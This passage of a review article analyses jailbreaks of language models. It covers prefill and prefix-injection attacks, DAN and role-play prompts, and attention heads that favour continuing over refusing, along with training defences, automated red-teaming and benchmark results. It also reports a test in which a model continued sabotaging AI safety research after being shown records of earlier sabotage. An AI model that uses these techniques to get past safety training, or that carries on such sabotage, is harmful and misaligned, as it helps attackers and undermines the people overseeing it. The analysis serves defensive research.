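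This last measure gives an attacker 115 tries per request, which would raise the success rate even without prefill. Struppek and colleagues therefore also sent each request 115 times without prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, so prefill added relatively little for that model. Most of the other large models refused far more reliably until the researchers added prefill. Larger models within a family were generally no safer, and in one Qwen3 family they were more vulnerable.

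The classic opening, a generic promise to help, has become a weak attack. It succeeded on an average of 19.6% of requests across the six models, compared with 47.1% when the promise named the subject of the request and 73.7% for the best of the more elaborate openings. Developers may have trained their models to recover from the familiar phrase. But a generic promise also constrains the rest of the answer less, so its low success rate does not prove that training improved.

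Models that reason before answering have more opportunity to recover from a prefill, but an attacker can adapt to the reasoning stage. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, all 23 kinds of prefill together succeeded on only 25% of requests when placed at the start of the model's reasoning. When the researchers prevented the model from reasoning first, the prefills succeeded on at least 99%. A prefill tailored to GPT-OSS, which the researchers wrote without much effort, succeeded on 92.2% even though the model still reasoned first.

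Some other reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.7, often refused only in the final answer, after writing out the harmful information in their reasoning. The researchers counted these cases as successful attacks because this information was usually well organized, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code.

Prefill on open models poses less practical risk than these rates suggest, because anyone who can use prefill can also use a version of the model with its refusals removed. Struppek and colleagues tested such versions of three of the models, which gave harmful answers to 78% to 98% of the requests without any prefill.

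### Competition between continuing and refusing

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether continuing and refusing compete inside a model, which success rates alone cannot show. They changed the strength of individual attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Their attack uses a phrase that invites the model to continue. Models usually refuse when the phrase is inside the user's message, but often comply when it comes after the message, where the answer should begin.

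To find the heads responsible, the researchers ran Llama 2 7B chat on both versions of the prompt. They copied the activity of one head at a time from the jailbroken run into the refusing run and measured how much the output changed. Only a few heads had a pronounced effect. They then silenced each of these heads during an attack. They called a head a safety head if silencing it made the attack succeed more often, and a continuation head if silencing it made the attack succeed less often.

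Next, they multiplied the output of selected heads by five and repeated the attack on three sets of harmful requests.

| Change to Llama 2 7B chat | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| One safety head amplified | 11.7% | 21.0% | 41.0% |
| Three safety heads amplified | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| One continuation head amplified | 53.9% | 53.0% | 88.0% |
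| Three continuation heads amplified | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |

This is direct evidence of competition, since strengthening either group of heads shifts the outcome towards the behaviour that group promotes while the prompt stays the same. The evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because the researchers had already sorted the heads by their effect on attack success. They also generated only the first 32 tokens of each answer, which shows whether the model starts to comply but not whether it later switches to refusing.

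The safety heads had different functions in different models. Deng and colleagues separated recognising harm from refusing by asking models to accept harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. Silencing a safety head in Llama cut its recognition of harmful requests from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen2.5 7B, silencing one made no difference, but amplifying it fivefold cut the score from 97.1% to 44.6%, apparently because the model refused even the requests it had been told to accept.

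The researchers then steered the models toward the safety heads and away from the continuation heads. On Qwen2.5, this cut attack success on JailbreakBench from 36% to 9%, but it also lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 72.5% to 61.6%. A copy trained to imitate the steered model had 8% attack success and an instruction-following score of 71.9%. Ordinary safety finetuning left attack success at 18% and cut the instruction-following score to 59.2%. Resisting this attack therefore did not require giving up much instruction following, though the researchers had selected the heads using the same kind of attack.

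Other studies also support the idea of separate heads but place them in different layers. *JailbreakLens* (2024) located affirmation and refusal heads in the same positions in Llama 2 and in Vicuna, a chat model built on it, which suggests that the heads formed during the shared pretraining. In the 7B models these were in layers 26 and 21, whereas Deng and colleagues' examples of a safety and a continuation head in Llama 2 7B were in layers 27 and 13. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that removing refusal heads reduced refusals more than removing random heads did, but its most influential heads were in the lower layers. These differences make it hard to predict how the competition works in much larger models.

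A model may also contain the information it needs to stop, even deep into a harmful answer, without that information reliably changing the next token. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and reading the model's internal state there. Harmful and harmless answers were easy to tell apart at the marker, and became easier to tell apart as the answer got longer. The signal was much weaker in the answer's ordinary tokens.

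### The Fable 5 finding

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 is somewhat more vulnerable to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models. Fable 5 is the same model with additional external filters. Anthropic ran the tests on Mythos 5, so the results reflect the model's training rather than those filters.

In Anthropic's audit, an investigator model could insert complete, invented replies in which Mythos 5 appeared to have already behaved badly, and a judge then scored how concerning its later behaviour was. Mythos 5 scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worse than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. The audit covered both harmful requests from users and misconduct on the model's own initiative, so the score does not measure jailbreaks alone. The finding also does not mean that a few agreeable words make Fable 5 answer dangerous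 questions.

The other result comes from AISI, which gave the models records of work in which they had apparently begun to sabotage AI safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 did not sabotage research in tests without such a record.

These results suggest that the tendency to stay consistent can extend from a sentence to a whole sequence of actions, although they are not attack success rates for harmful requests. They also show that greater capability does not reliably weaken this tendency, since Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had trained. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the June figures do not describe its newest models.

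### What providers still allow

Anthropic's earlier guide *Prefill Claude's response* recommended that developers use prefill to enforce a data format or keep the model in character during role-play. According to the system card, however, outside users generally cannot prefill answers from Opus 4.6 or any newer Claude model.

Anthropic is also removing the prefill option from its smaller models. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), prefills written for Haiku 4.5 can produce an error on Haiku 5.5, released in October. Anthropic also scheduled Sonnet 4.5, which predates the restriction, for retirement on November 30. Safety may not be the only reason for the change. According to the older guide, prefill did not work with extended thinking, and Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 always have some form of thinking switched on.

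Blocking partial answers does not stop a developer from inventing whole earlier replies, as in Anthropic's audit. Fable 5.2 rejects some altered conversations, but the check described in the release notes applies when a request includes the model's own reasoning from a later turn. An invented history without that reasoning would not trigger it.

Struppek and colleagues noted in February 2026 that several providers' interfaces supported prefill, and no provider can remove it from an open model that people run themselves. Training has made some open models harder to attack this way, but tailored openings still work on the most resistant ones. The interface for the newest Claude models blocks prefill, so the attack's failure there is not evidence of whether the model itself would refuse after a harmful opening. Users can still ask for an agreeable opening in the prompt, which is prefix injection,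 and then only the model's training or an external filter can prevent a harmful answer.

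## Training that changes how the conflict is settled

Since 2023, developers have changed both the examples in their safety training and the behaviour they reward. Some of these changes could remove the conflict between objectives, so that refusing a harmful request no longer goes against anything else the model has learned. Others keep the conflict but change which objective takes priority, so that the model refuses more often. The rest extend safety training to more kinds of prompt without changing the objectives.

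| Method | What training encourages | Main effect on the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Obeying the higher-ranked source when instructions disagree | Re-ranks instructions from different sources |
| Deliberative alignment | Reasoning over written safety rules before answering | Re-ranks refusal and covers more cases |
| Safe completions | Answers that are both safe and useful | Removes part of the conflict inside the reward |
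| Adversarial training | Resisting an automated attacker while finishing the task | Covers more cases |
| Safety in pretraining | Predicting text that reflects the intended values | Could remove the conflict with text continuation |

Developers can combine these methods. OpenAI, for instance, built safe completions on top of deliberative alignment.

### Ranking instructions by their source

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize instructions by their source. System messages, in which application developers set the rules, ranked highest, followed by user messages and then text from tools such as a web browser. The training mainly targeted prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to take over an application by slipping instructions into text the model reads.

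The researchers generated two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different priority levels and taught the model to follow all of them. For conflicting instructions, they taught it to give the answer it would have given without the lower-ranked text, or to refuse if it could not proceed. Resistance to attempts to extract the system message was 63% higher than in a copy of the model that had similar finetuning but none of these examples.

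The paper attributes both jailbreaks and prompt injections to the lack of such a ranking, but it also acknowledges that jailbreaks often don't conflict with any earlier instruction. For example, a user might ask for something dangerous and tell the model to begin its reply with agreeable words. Both instructions come from the user, so they have the same rank, and they are compatible. They conflict with the model's training to refuse, which has no rank because it isn't an instruction in the conversation. Answering as if the lower-ranked text were absent doesn't help either, because without the user's message there is nothing to answer.

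If a developer adds a system message that forbids harmful answers, a harmful request breaks a higher-ranked rule. But the rule has to be specific. One system message in the paper tells a chatbot to be helpful and harmless, which gives both goals the same rank. A system message also offers no protection when the attacker writes it, as in the 2023 Evil Confidant attack on GPT-4.

Even so, the trained model's resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%. Ranking cannot explain this directly, because Wallace and colleagues put the jailbreaks in the system message, where nothing outranked them. The model may have learned to distrust any text that tells it to drop its rules. It also became more likely to refuse harmless requests inside jailbreak prompts, which suggests that it was reacting partly to how the prompt looked. The attacks may also have been partly familiar, since the researchers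 deliberately left out jailbreak data but describe teaching the model to refuse a user who tells it that it is now DAN.

That model is long obsolete, but developers still train models to rank instructions. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that the ranking depends on correct labels. If an attacker can make a web page look like a privileged message, this training makes the model more likely to obey it.

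*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a five-level hierarchy and accounts for the severity of violations during training. It treats platform safety as a level that tool outputs must not override. A safety rule that outranked both users and developers would also apply to a user's own harmful request. But ranking the rule that high would only restate that refusal should win, and the model would still have to recognise which requests the rule covers.

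### Reasoning over written rules

Developers had long used written safety rules to label training examples, but models learned only from the labels. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the rules themselves. OpenAI used it to train its o-series models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful without any safety data. It gives this model safety-related prompts along with the relevant rules, and the model produces reasoning that refers to the rules, followed by an answer. A reward model with access to the rules filters out poor examples. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and finetunes the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards responses that the same reward model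 scores highly. People write the rules, but they don't have to write or label any answers.

If the reinforcement learning includes a KL penalty, finetuning changes the reference model in the formula for refusal, and reinforcement learning supplies the reward gap. In the earlier worked example, the reference model refused only 0.1% of the time after an injected prefix, and a gap of 8β raised this to 75%. If finetuning first raised the reference model's refusal rate to 10%, the same gap would raise it to 99.7%. The conflict would remain, because the prefix would still make refusal less likely than for a plain request, but the model would usually refuse.

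Reasoning also lets the model work out what the user is asking for before it starts to answer. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for help evading the police, encodes the request with a simple letter-substitution cipher, and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The o1 model decodes the request in its reasoning, notices the trick, recalls the rule against helping with crime, and refuses. The method works here against both the disguised request and an instruction meant to get the model to comply. But it depends on nobody tampering with the reasoning, and attackers have since jailbroken OpenAI's open reasoning model by writing the start of its reasoning themselves.

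OpenAI found that o1 was jailbroken less often than GPT-4o and rival models and refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 differs from those models in much more than its safety training, so ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes, are more informative. The paper's introduction, reprinted in the Chinese-language commentary *LLMs之o3*, summarises the ablations as showing that imitating the rule-based reasoning gave the model "a strong prior" and that reinforcement learning then refined that reasoning. Both stages therefore contributed, but this finding does not separate the benefit of knowing the rules from that of having more time to think.

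Tests on open models suggest that the old behaviour can still appear after this kind of training. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on safety reasoning written by seven other models. They sampled eight answers to each harmful request. In many cases where a single answer was harmful, more than half of the eight were safe. The models had learned to refuse such requests but did not do so reliably, so an attacker who can keep trying has an advantage.

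Pathmanathan and Huang also compared each model's token probabilities before and after this training. The probabilities changed less on harmful answers than on safe ones, so the harmful answers seemed to come from behaviour that the training had barely changed. Qi and colleagues found something similar in Llama 2, where safety training had altered little beyond the opening tokens.

To use this difference, the researchers picked whichever of the eight answers produced an internal state least like the original model's. Choosing answers this way lowered attack success on DAN prompts by an average of 28.2% after finetuning and 21.9% after reinforcement learning. After finetuning, it also lowered scores by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a general-knowledge test.

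These results support Wei and colleagues' view that later training leaves much of the earlier model in place. They may not apply fully to OpenAI's models, because the small models learned by imitating other models' reasoning, whereas OpenAI's method trains a model on its own reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang also used the same safety classifier to supply the reward and to judge the attacks, so attack success after reinforcement learning may be higher than they measured.

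Written rules may not be the best training material either. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) found that long, explicit safety codes consistently made models less helpful but only sometimes made them less harmful. Short rules combined with example cases generalized better and gave more protection against attacks. *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* (2026) offers a possible reason: training on explicit rules creates a rigid link between recalling a rule and refusing. A model trained this way may refuse whenever it recalls a rule, even if the rule doesn't apply.

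### Rewarding the answer instead of the refusal

OpenAI changed the reward used to train GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model either to comply or to refuse makes its response depend too much on how the user words the request. In their example, two prompts ask for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and refused the more suspicious-sounding one.

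Their method first teaches the model three kinds of response by example. It can answer fully, give only general and safe information, or refuse and suggest an alternative. Reinforcement learning then scores each response for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

reward = h × s

Because the reward multiplies the helpfulness score by the safety score s, a seriously unsafe answer (s = 0) earns nothing, however closely it follows the user's instructions. If the scores were added, following an attacker's formatting instructions could help a harmful answer make up for being unsafe. Multiplying them removes this part of the conflict. A response can also count as helpful without doing what the user asked, for example by explaining a refusal clearly or offering a safe alternative.

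The invented scores in this table illustrate how this affects a harmful request. The last column, calculated from the KL formula with β = 0.1, is the factor by which training multiplies each response's odds relative to the full harmful answer.

| Response | h | s | Reward | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full harmful answer | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 2.7 |
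| Vague, partly unsafe answer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 90 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 403 |

A bare refusal receives little reward because it is not very helpful. Training rewards refusals that offer useful alternatives, but it also rewards a vague, slightly unsafe answer more than a bare refusal. The method therefore depends on the helpfulness model scoring good refusals highly enough and the safety model detecting partial harm.

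Safe completions should also weaken the attacks that Wei and colleagues described. A general, harmless discussion of the subject can follow an agreeable opening more naturally than a refusal can, so a model trained this way can continue safely after an injected prefix. It can also obey a ban on apologies while withholding the dangerous details. But Yuan and colleagues did not set out to test this, and they used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users rather than a collection of jailbreaks.

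Their controlled experiment is still useful because it separates the effect of safety retraining from that of scale. They trained two models similar to o4-mini with the same architecture, pretraining and other post-training, but taught one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The safe-completion model was safer on requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. On openly malicious requests, the two were about equally safe overall, but the safe-completion model did slightly worse on requests for help with crime. The researchers think its extra failures were mostly minor, as would be expected from the multiplied reward.

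The difference between OpenAI's released models was much larger. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers to malicious requests 10 percentage points more often than o3. Changing the safety training alone had made little difference on such requests, so much of this improvement probably came from the models' other differences, which include architecture, data and general capability.

The clearest benefit of safe completions was that failures were less severe. People who rated answers without seeing OpenAI's policy judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's, and the share they called clearly unsafe fell by a third. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It matters that these raters did not see the policy, because OpenAI had meanwhile relaxed its rules on discussing crime, and a grader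 applying the new rules would accept some answers that the old ones prohibited.

The attack success rate may barely change between a refusal-trained model and a safe-completion model even when the second model's answers are much less dangerous. If a judge counts every harmful, on-topic answer equally, a vague hint and a complete set of instructions are both successes. A careless judge may even count a safe general answer as a success because it discusses the forbidden subject.

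### Training against an automated attacker

Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks and rewards it for responding properly. Its main limit is the supply of attacks, since people write them slowly and a model may learn to resist only the ones it has seen. *The Instruction Hierarchy* used language models to write some of its attacks. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI later trained attackers with reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its Atlas browser agent.

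OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) presents the company's strongest automated attacker so far, trained with as much computation as some of its largest post-training runs. GPT-Red trained alongside varied defending models in simulated tasks. Each task specifies what the attacker can change, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red sends an attack, observes the response and tries again.

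Reinforcement learning rewards GPT-Red when a defender fails, and rewards the defender for both resisting the attack and completing its original task. If defenders were rewarded only for resisting, they could do well by refusing to read any emails. As the defenders improve, old attacks earn less reward, so GPT-Red has to find new ones.

An attacker trained this way can settle on one trick and repeat it with minor variations. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addressed this by also rewarding attacks for differing from earlier attempts. OpenAI instead relies on defenders that keep improving and a wide range of tasks.

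Once GPT-Red had finished training, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. An earlier version of GPT-Red had discovered a type of prompt injection that presents fake reasoning to the model. These injections succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 0.05% of the time. OpenAI says that it checked for unnecessary refusals and that the model's normal capabilities were unaffected.

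Even with a 0.05% success rate per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance is probably lower because successes tend to cluster in particular tasks.

The 0.05% also comes from attacks by GPT-Red, which GPT-5.6 had trained against. OpenAI measured it on tasks kept out of training, which shows that the model's resistance carries over to new situations. A held-out attacker, whose attacks played no part in training, would test whether the model resists unfamiliar tactics or only GPT-Red's. That attacker would also need to be strong. In a test on GPT-5.1, human attackers succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%, so resisting those people would not be very reassuring. A demanding test would train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6 and see which of its attacks succeeded.

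Such a test could probe GPT-Red's known gaps. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks spread over several turns of conversation and limited in attacks that use images. Training against it may do little to protect a model from either kind of attack.

GPT-Red's published results concern prompt injection, where the user has a legitimate task and the attacker is a third party whose instructions the model should ignore. In a competing-objectives jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the model has to decide whether the task itself is acceptable. The same training loop could work with an attacker that plays the user, and the 2024 study trained attackers to elicit unsafe answers as well as to inject prompts. The defender would then need a reward for helping with legitimate requests that resemble the attacks. Otherwise, it could earn its reward by refusing anything suspicious.

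OpenAI has also used automated attackers to search for universal jailbreaks. For GPT-5.6, it says it used the results to improve the coverage of safeguards around the model. That would lower the whole system's attack success rate without resolving the conflict between the model's objectives.

Adversarial training addresses the best remaining argument for pessimism, that a developer sets the reward before seeing the attack. With an automated search for attacks during training, the developer can find many of the situations where refusal would otherwise be unlikely and reward it there. But training eventually stops, and an attacker can then look for situations the search missed. Adversarial training therefore covers more cases but doesn't remove the conflict that produces them.

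### Safety in pretraining

Wei and colleagues suggested building human values into pretraining because all later training starts from what the model learned there. If pretraining made refusal a natural continuation of a dangerous request, even after an agreeable opening, the reference odds of refusal would be higher, and a smaller reward would be enough to make the model refuse.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues had tested a version of this idea earlier in 2023, in *Pretraining language models with human preferences*. During pretraining, a marker based on human preference scores labels the text that follows as desirable or undesirable, and the model learns to predict the text given the marker. When people later use the model, the software always supplies the marker for desirable text. According to *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), this conditioning made models safer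 without making them less capable.

This training makes harmful text less likely, but the model still sees such text and learns to produce it after the marker for harmful text. In the terms of Wolf and colleagues' theorem, training labels the well-behaved and badly behaved sources but keeps both. A prompt that strongly resembles the badly behaved source might still bring it out, even when the marker for acceptable text is present.

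Even perfect pretraining would remove only one side of the conflict, because a chatbot also has to learn to follow instructions. Prefix injection begins with a harmless instruction about how to start the answer, so a model strongly inclined to refuse dangerous requests could still have to choose between refusing and following that instruction. Pretraining could make the choice easier by making a harmful answer less likely to follow an agreeable opening.

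Another pretraining remedy is to remove dangerous knowledge, for example by leaving detailed material on dangerous pathogens out of the training text. This need not make the model any more likely to refuse, but a jailbroken model's answers should be less accurate or less complete. As with safe completions, attack success could stay the same while the model became far less dangerous.

The two remedies also suit different harms. Leaving out knowledge makes most sense for rare technical information that few legitimate users need. It would do little against harassment or fraud, which mainly require the ability to write convincingly. It could also fail if the model has a search tool or the attacker pastes the missing information into the prompt. Values could in principle cover all of these cases, but a jailbreak can override them, whereas it cannot extract facts the model never learned.

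In its September 2026 account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI lists "pre-training interventions" among several long-running alignment efforts but doesn't describe them. The improvements it reports alongside them concern whether Astra respects security restrictions during its own work, not whether it resists users' jailbreaks. OpenAI attributes Astra's better refusal of harmful cyber requests to new training techniques but doesn't say at which stage of training it applied them.

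On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, which could refer to scale as much as to safety. Astra's improved robustness is therefore not yet evidence for Wei and colleagues' remedy. OpenAI would first have to compare Astra with a model that had the same later training but ordinary pretraining.

### Changing the objective while keeping the data fixed

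Most of these methods change the training examples and the objective together, which makes it hard to tell which one matters. Vennemeyer and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the objective. They started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 2024 model that already had safety training, and trained it further on harmless material in four subjects using six objectives. They tested the resulting models with five attacks, including prefix injection, DAN, a simple role-play and translation into Zulu.

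Ordinary finetuning teaches the model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) teaches it to prefer a good answer to a bad one, and ORPO combines the two. KL-regularized finetuning adds a penalty for departing from the starting model. Conditional finetuning labels examples with safe or unsafe markers. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half the training prompts, which is meant to teach the model to link such behaviour with being asked for it.

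The table shows average attack success over all five attacks and all amounts of training.

| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Conditional finetuning | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
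| KL-regularized finetuning | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |

The margins of error are 1.0 to 1.9 percentage points, so the methods do not clearly differ in engineering, law or cybersecurity. In mathematics, ORPO did best and KL-regularized finetuning did worst.

Vennemeyer and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the KL penalty substantially limits vulnerability, based on how attack success changed as training continued. The training objectives performed similarly after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, attack success had risen fastest with ordinary finetuning and DPO, and more slowly with ORPO and the KL penalty. Averages over all amounts of training can hide a late divergence like this, but they are still hard to reconcile with that conclusion, at least in mathematics, where the KL penalty had the highest average attack success of the six objectives.

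The more robust objectives also differed in how well the trained models did mathematics. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics training, attacks succeeded at similar rates, 8.7% with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting. But the ORPO model solved only 60.0% of the mathematics problems, while the model trained with inoculation prompting solved 73.5%.

The experiment also didn't hold the data completely fixed. DPO and ORPO need bad answers to compare with good ones, and the researchers included unsafe answers among the bad ones. ORPO's advantage could come partly from this extra safety data, but not entirely, because DPO used it too and became more vulnerable than ORPO.

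The test of the KL penalty is particularly weak. The researchers set the penalty's coefficient to only 0.001, and their printed formula subtracts the penalty from a loss that training minimises, which would reward the model for drifting away from the reference model. The minus sign is probably a misprint, but it makes the poor result in mathematics harder to interpret.

A more basic limitation is that *Objective Matters* starts from a safety-trained model. A KL penalty that keeps the model close to that starting point should help preserve refusals, as a similar penalty did for Qi and colleagues. Wei and colleagues, however, were concerned with a penalty that ties a model to one that has not yet learned to refuse. The study therefore provides some evidence that the objective affects how quickly later training erodes robustness, but it does not show which objective would best settle the conflict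 when a model is first trained to refuse.

Reinforcement learning may also matter less for safety than Wei and colleagues' focus on its objective implies. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that pretrained versions of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, given only supervised finetuning on example answers, scored much like the production models on several safety and alignment tests. These tests were not mainly about jailbreaks, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning adds robustness under attack. But if supervised finetuning produces most of a model's safety behavior, developers may be able to reduce the conflict before any KL penalty applies, by choosing better examples for finetuning the model that reinforcement learning starts from.

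## Older attack prompts tested on later models

The role-play prompts and prefix injections from 2023 now fail on most leading models when testers send them unchanged, but a few newer models are easier to break with an old prompt than the models they replaced. Because these attacks are fixed, a lower success rate shows that a developer has dealt with a known prompt, perhaps without changing how the model handles the conflict between objectives that the prompt exploits.

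### OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to o3-mini

*LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same conflict-based prompts on five OpenAI models. All five are now out of date, but they span the period in which most of the old prompts stopped working. The 630 test questions cover 76 types of crime, many of them taken from California law. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored each answer from 1 (a refusal or a useless reply) to 5 (detailed and specific help with the crime). The researchers ran every attack three times and averaged the scores.

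| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Prefix injection with refusal suppression | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Role-play with refusal suppression | 3.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Order to ignore ethics, with refusal suppression | 4.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DAN | 4.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
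| Question moved into the past tense | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Persuasion, best of five techniques | 4.5 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

An average harmfulness score is not an attack success rate, since an average of 2.5 could come from many vague answers or fewer detailed ones. But an average that rounds to 1.0 is below 1.05, so at most 5% of answers scored above 1 and at most about 1% scored 5.

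The DAN prompt and the instruction to ignore ethics had almost stopped working by GPT-4o. The role-play attack kept working for longer. It gives the model a respectable job, as an assistant gathering material for a television crime drama, instead of a character without rules. This makes the prompt harder to recognise as an attack and the request seem more acceptable, so the attack relies partly on gaps in what safety training covered.

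The fixed prompts that still had some effect on o1 and o3-mini were persuasion and past-tense rewording, neither of which gives the model an instruction that competes with refusing. OpenAI seems to have dealt first with the fixed prompts that do. Two adaptive attacks, PAIR and TAP, still had average scores between 4.1 and 4.7 on both models.

These results cannot show how each conflict changed separately. The first three attacks all include refusal suppression, and the DAN prompts printed in the paper end with the same style rules. If a model refuses because it recognises DAN, the style rules might still work on their own.

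The same prompts also fared differently with other developers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, averaged 1.5 under prefix injection, 1.5 under role-play and 1.7 under DAN, but 4.2 under the order to ignore ethics, which had no effect on GPT-4o. (The paper's text calls this model robust to all the fixed prompts, but its own table shows this exception.)

### Filters and retraining in Gemini

The LJ-Bench results for Google's Gemini separate the effect of external filters from the effect of changing the model. Tseng and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 Pro with a stricter and a looser filter setting, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with blocking switched off. They also scored the answers with a second judge, StrongREJECT.

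StrongREJECT is a benchmark designed to avoid counting empty answers as jailbreaks. Its judge decides whether the model refused and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. Nguyen and colleagues give the formula:

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is the specificity rating, and c is the convincingness rating. A refusal scores 0, an answer rated 2 on both scales scores 0.25, and a fully specific and convincing answer scores 1.

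In the table, the first number is the average on the five-point scale and the number in brackets is the StrongREJECT score.

| Attack | Gemini 1.0 Pro, stricter filter | Gemini 1.0 Pro, looser filter | Gemini 1.5 Pro, no blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 1.5 (0.2) | 1.7 (0.2) | 1.0 (0.0) |
| Prefix injection with refusal suppression | 2.2 (0.4) | 3.5 (0.6) | 1.0 (0.0) |
| Role-play with refusal suppression | 1.9 (0.3) | 2.4 (0.4) | 1.6 (0.2) |
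| Order to ignore ethics, with refusal suppression | 2.1 (0.3) | 2.8 (0.5) | 1.1 (0.0) |
| DAN | 2.2 (0.3) | 2.6 (0.4) | 3.0 (0.5) |

Changing the filter setting on the same model lowered the score for prefix injection from 3.5 to 2.2. A tester unaware of the setting could easily have mistaken this for better safety training. Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted prefix injection almost completely without any blocking, so its improvement must have come from the model itself.

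DAN was more effective on Gemini 1.5 Pro than on its predecessor, according to both judges. The missing filter may account for some of the increase, but the newer model was better at refusing plain questions. If Google had taught it to put refusal ahead of any competing instruction, DAN should have weakened along with prefix injection. It seems more likely that retraining made the model more resistant to prefix injection but not to DAN.

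A StrongREJECT score already at the safe end of the scale cannot show further improvement. It also does not prove that an attack never works, since Tseng and colleagues note that some prompts still succeeded in cases where the score rounded to 0.0. A model can score perfectly on an old prompt and still be seriously vulnerable to a new one. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.0 under prefix injection but 0.8 under PAIR. On the five-point scale, OpenAI's o1 scored 1.0 under DAN but 4.6 under TAP.

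### Different judges on the same answers

*JailMeter* tested 11 attacks on eight GPT and four Llama models, using 60 harmful questions. The attacks again generally succeeded less often on newer models, and the decline was clearest among models of the same family. Of the 11 attacks, DAN most clearly relies on competing objectives. Most of the others disguise the request, spread it over several turns or fill the prompt with examples of harmful answers.

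The researchers prepared the attack prompts using two old models, Llama 2 7B and GPT-4o mini, instead of preparing new ones for each target. Even PAIR, which normally revises its prompts in response to the target, therefore worked more like a fixed attack on the other models. Part of the decline may be only because prompts written for an old model transfer poorly to a new one.

*JailMeter* is most useful for its comparison of judges. The researchers collected 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, leaving out obvious refusals, and people labelled whether each one fully answered the harmful question. Three annotators who labelled the same 100 answers agreed closely (Fleiss's kappa of 0.86). The researchers then ran judges from earlier studies on the labelled answers.

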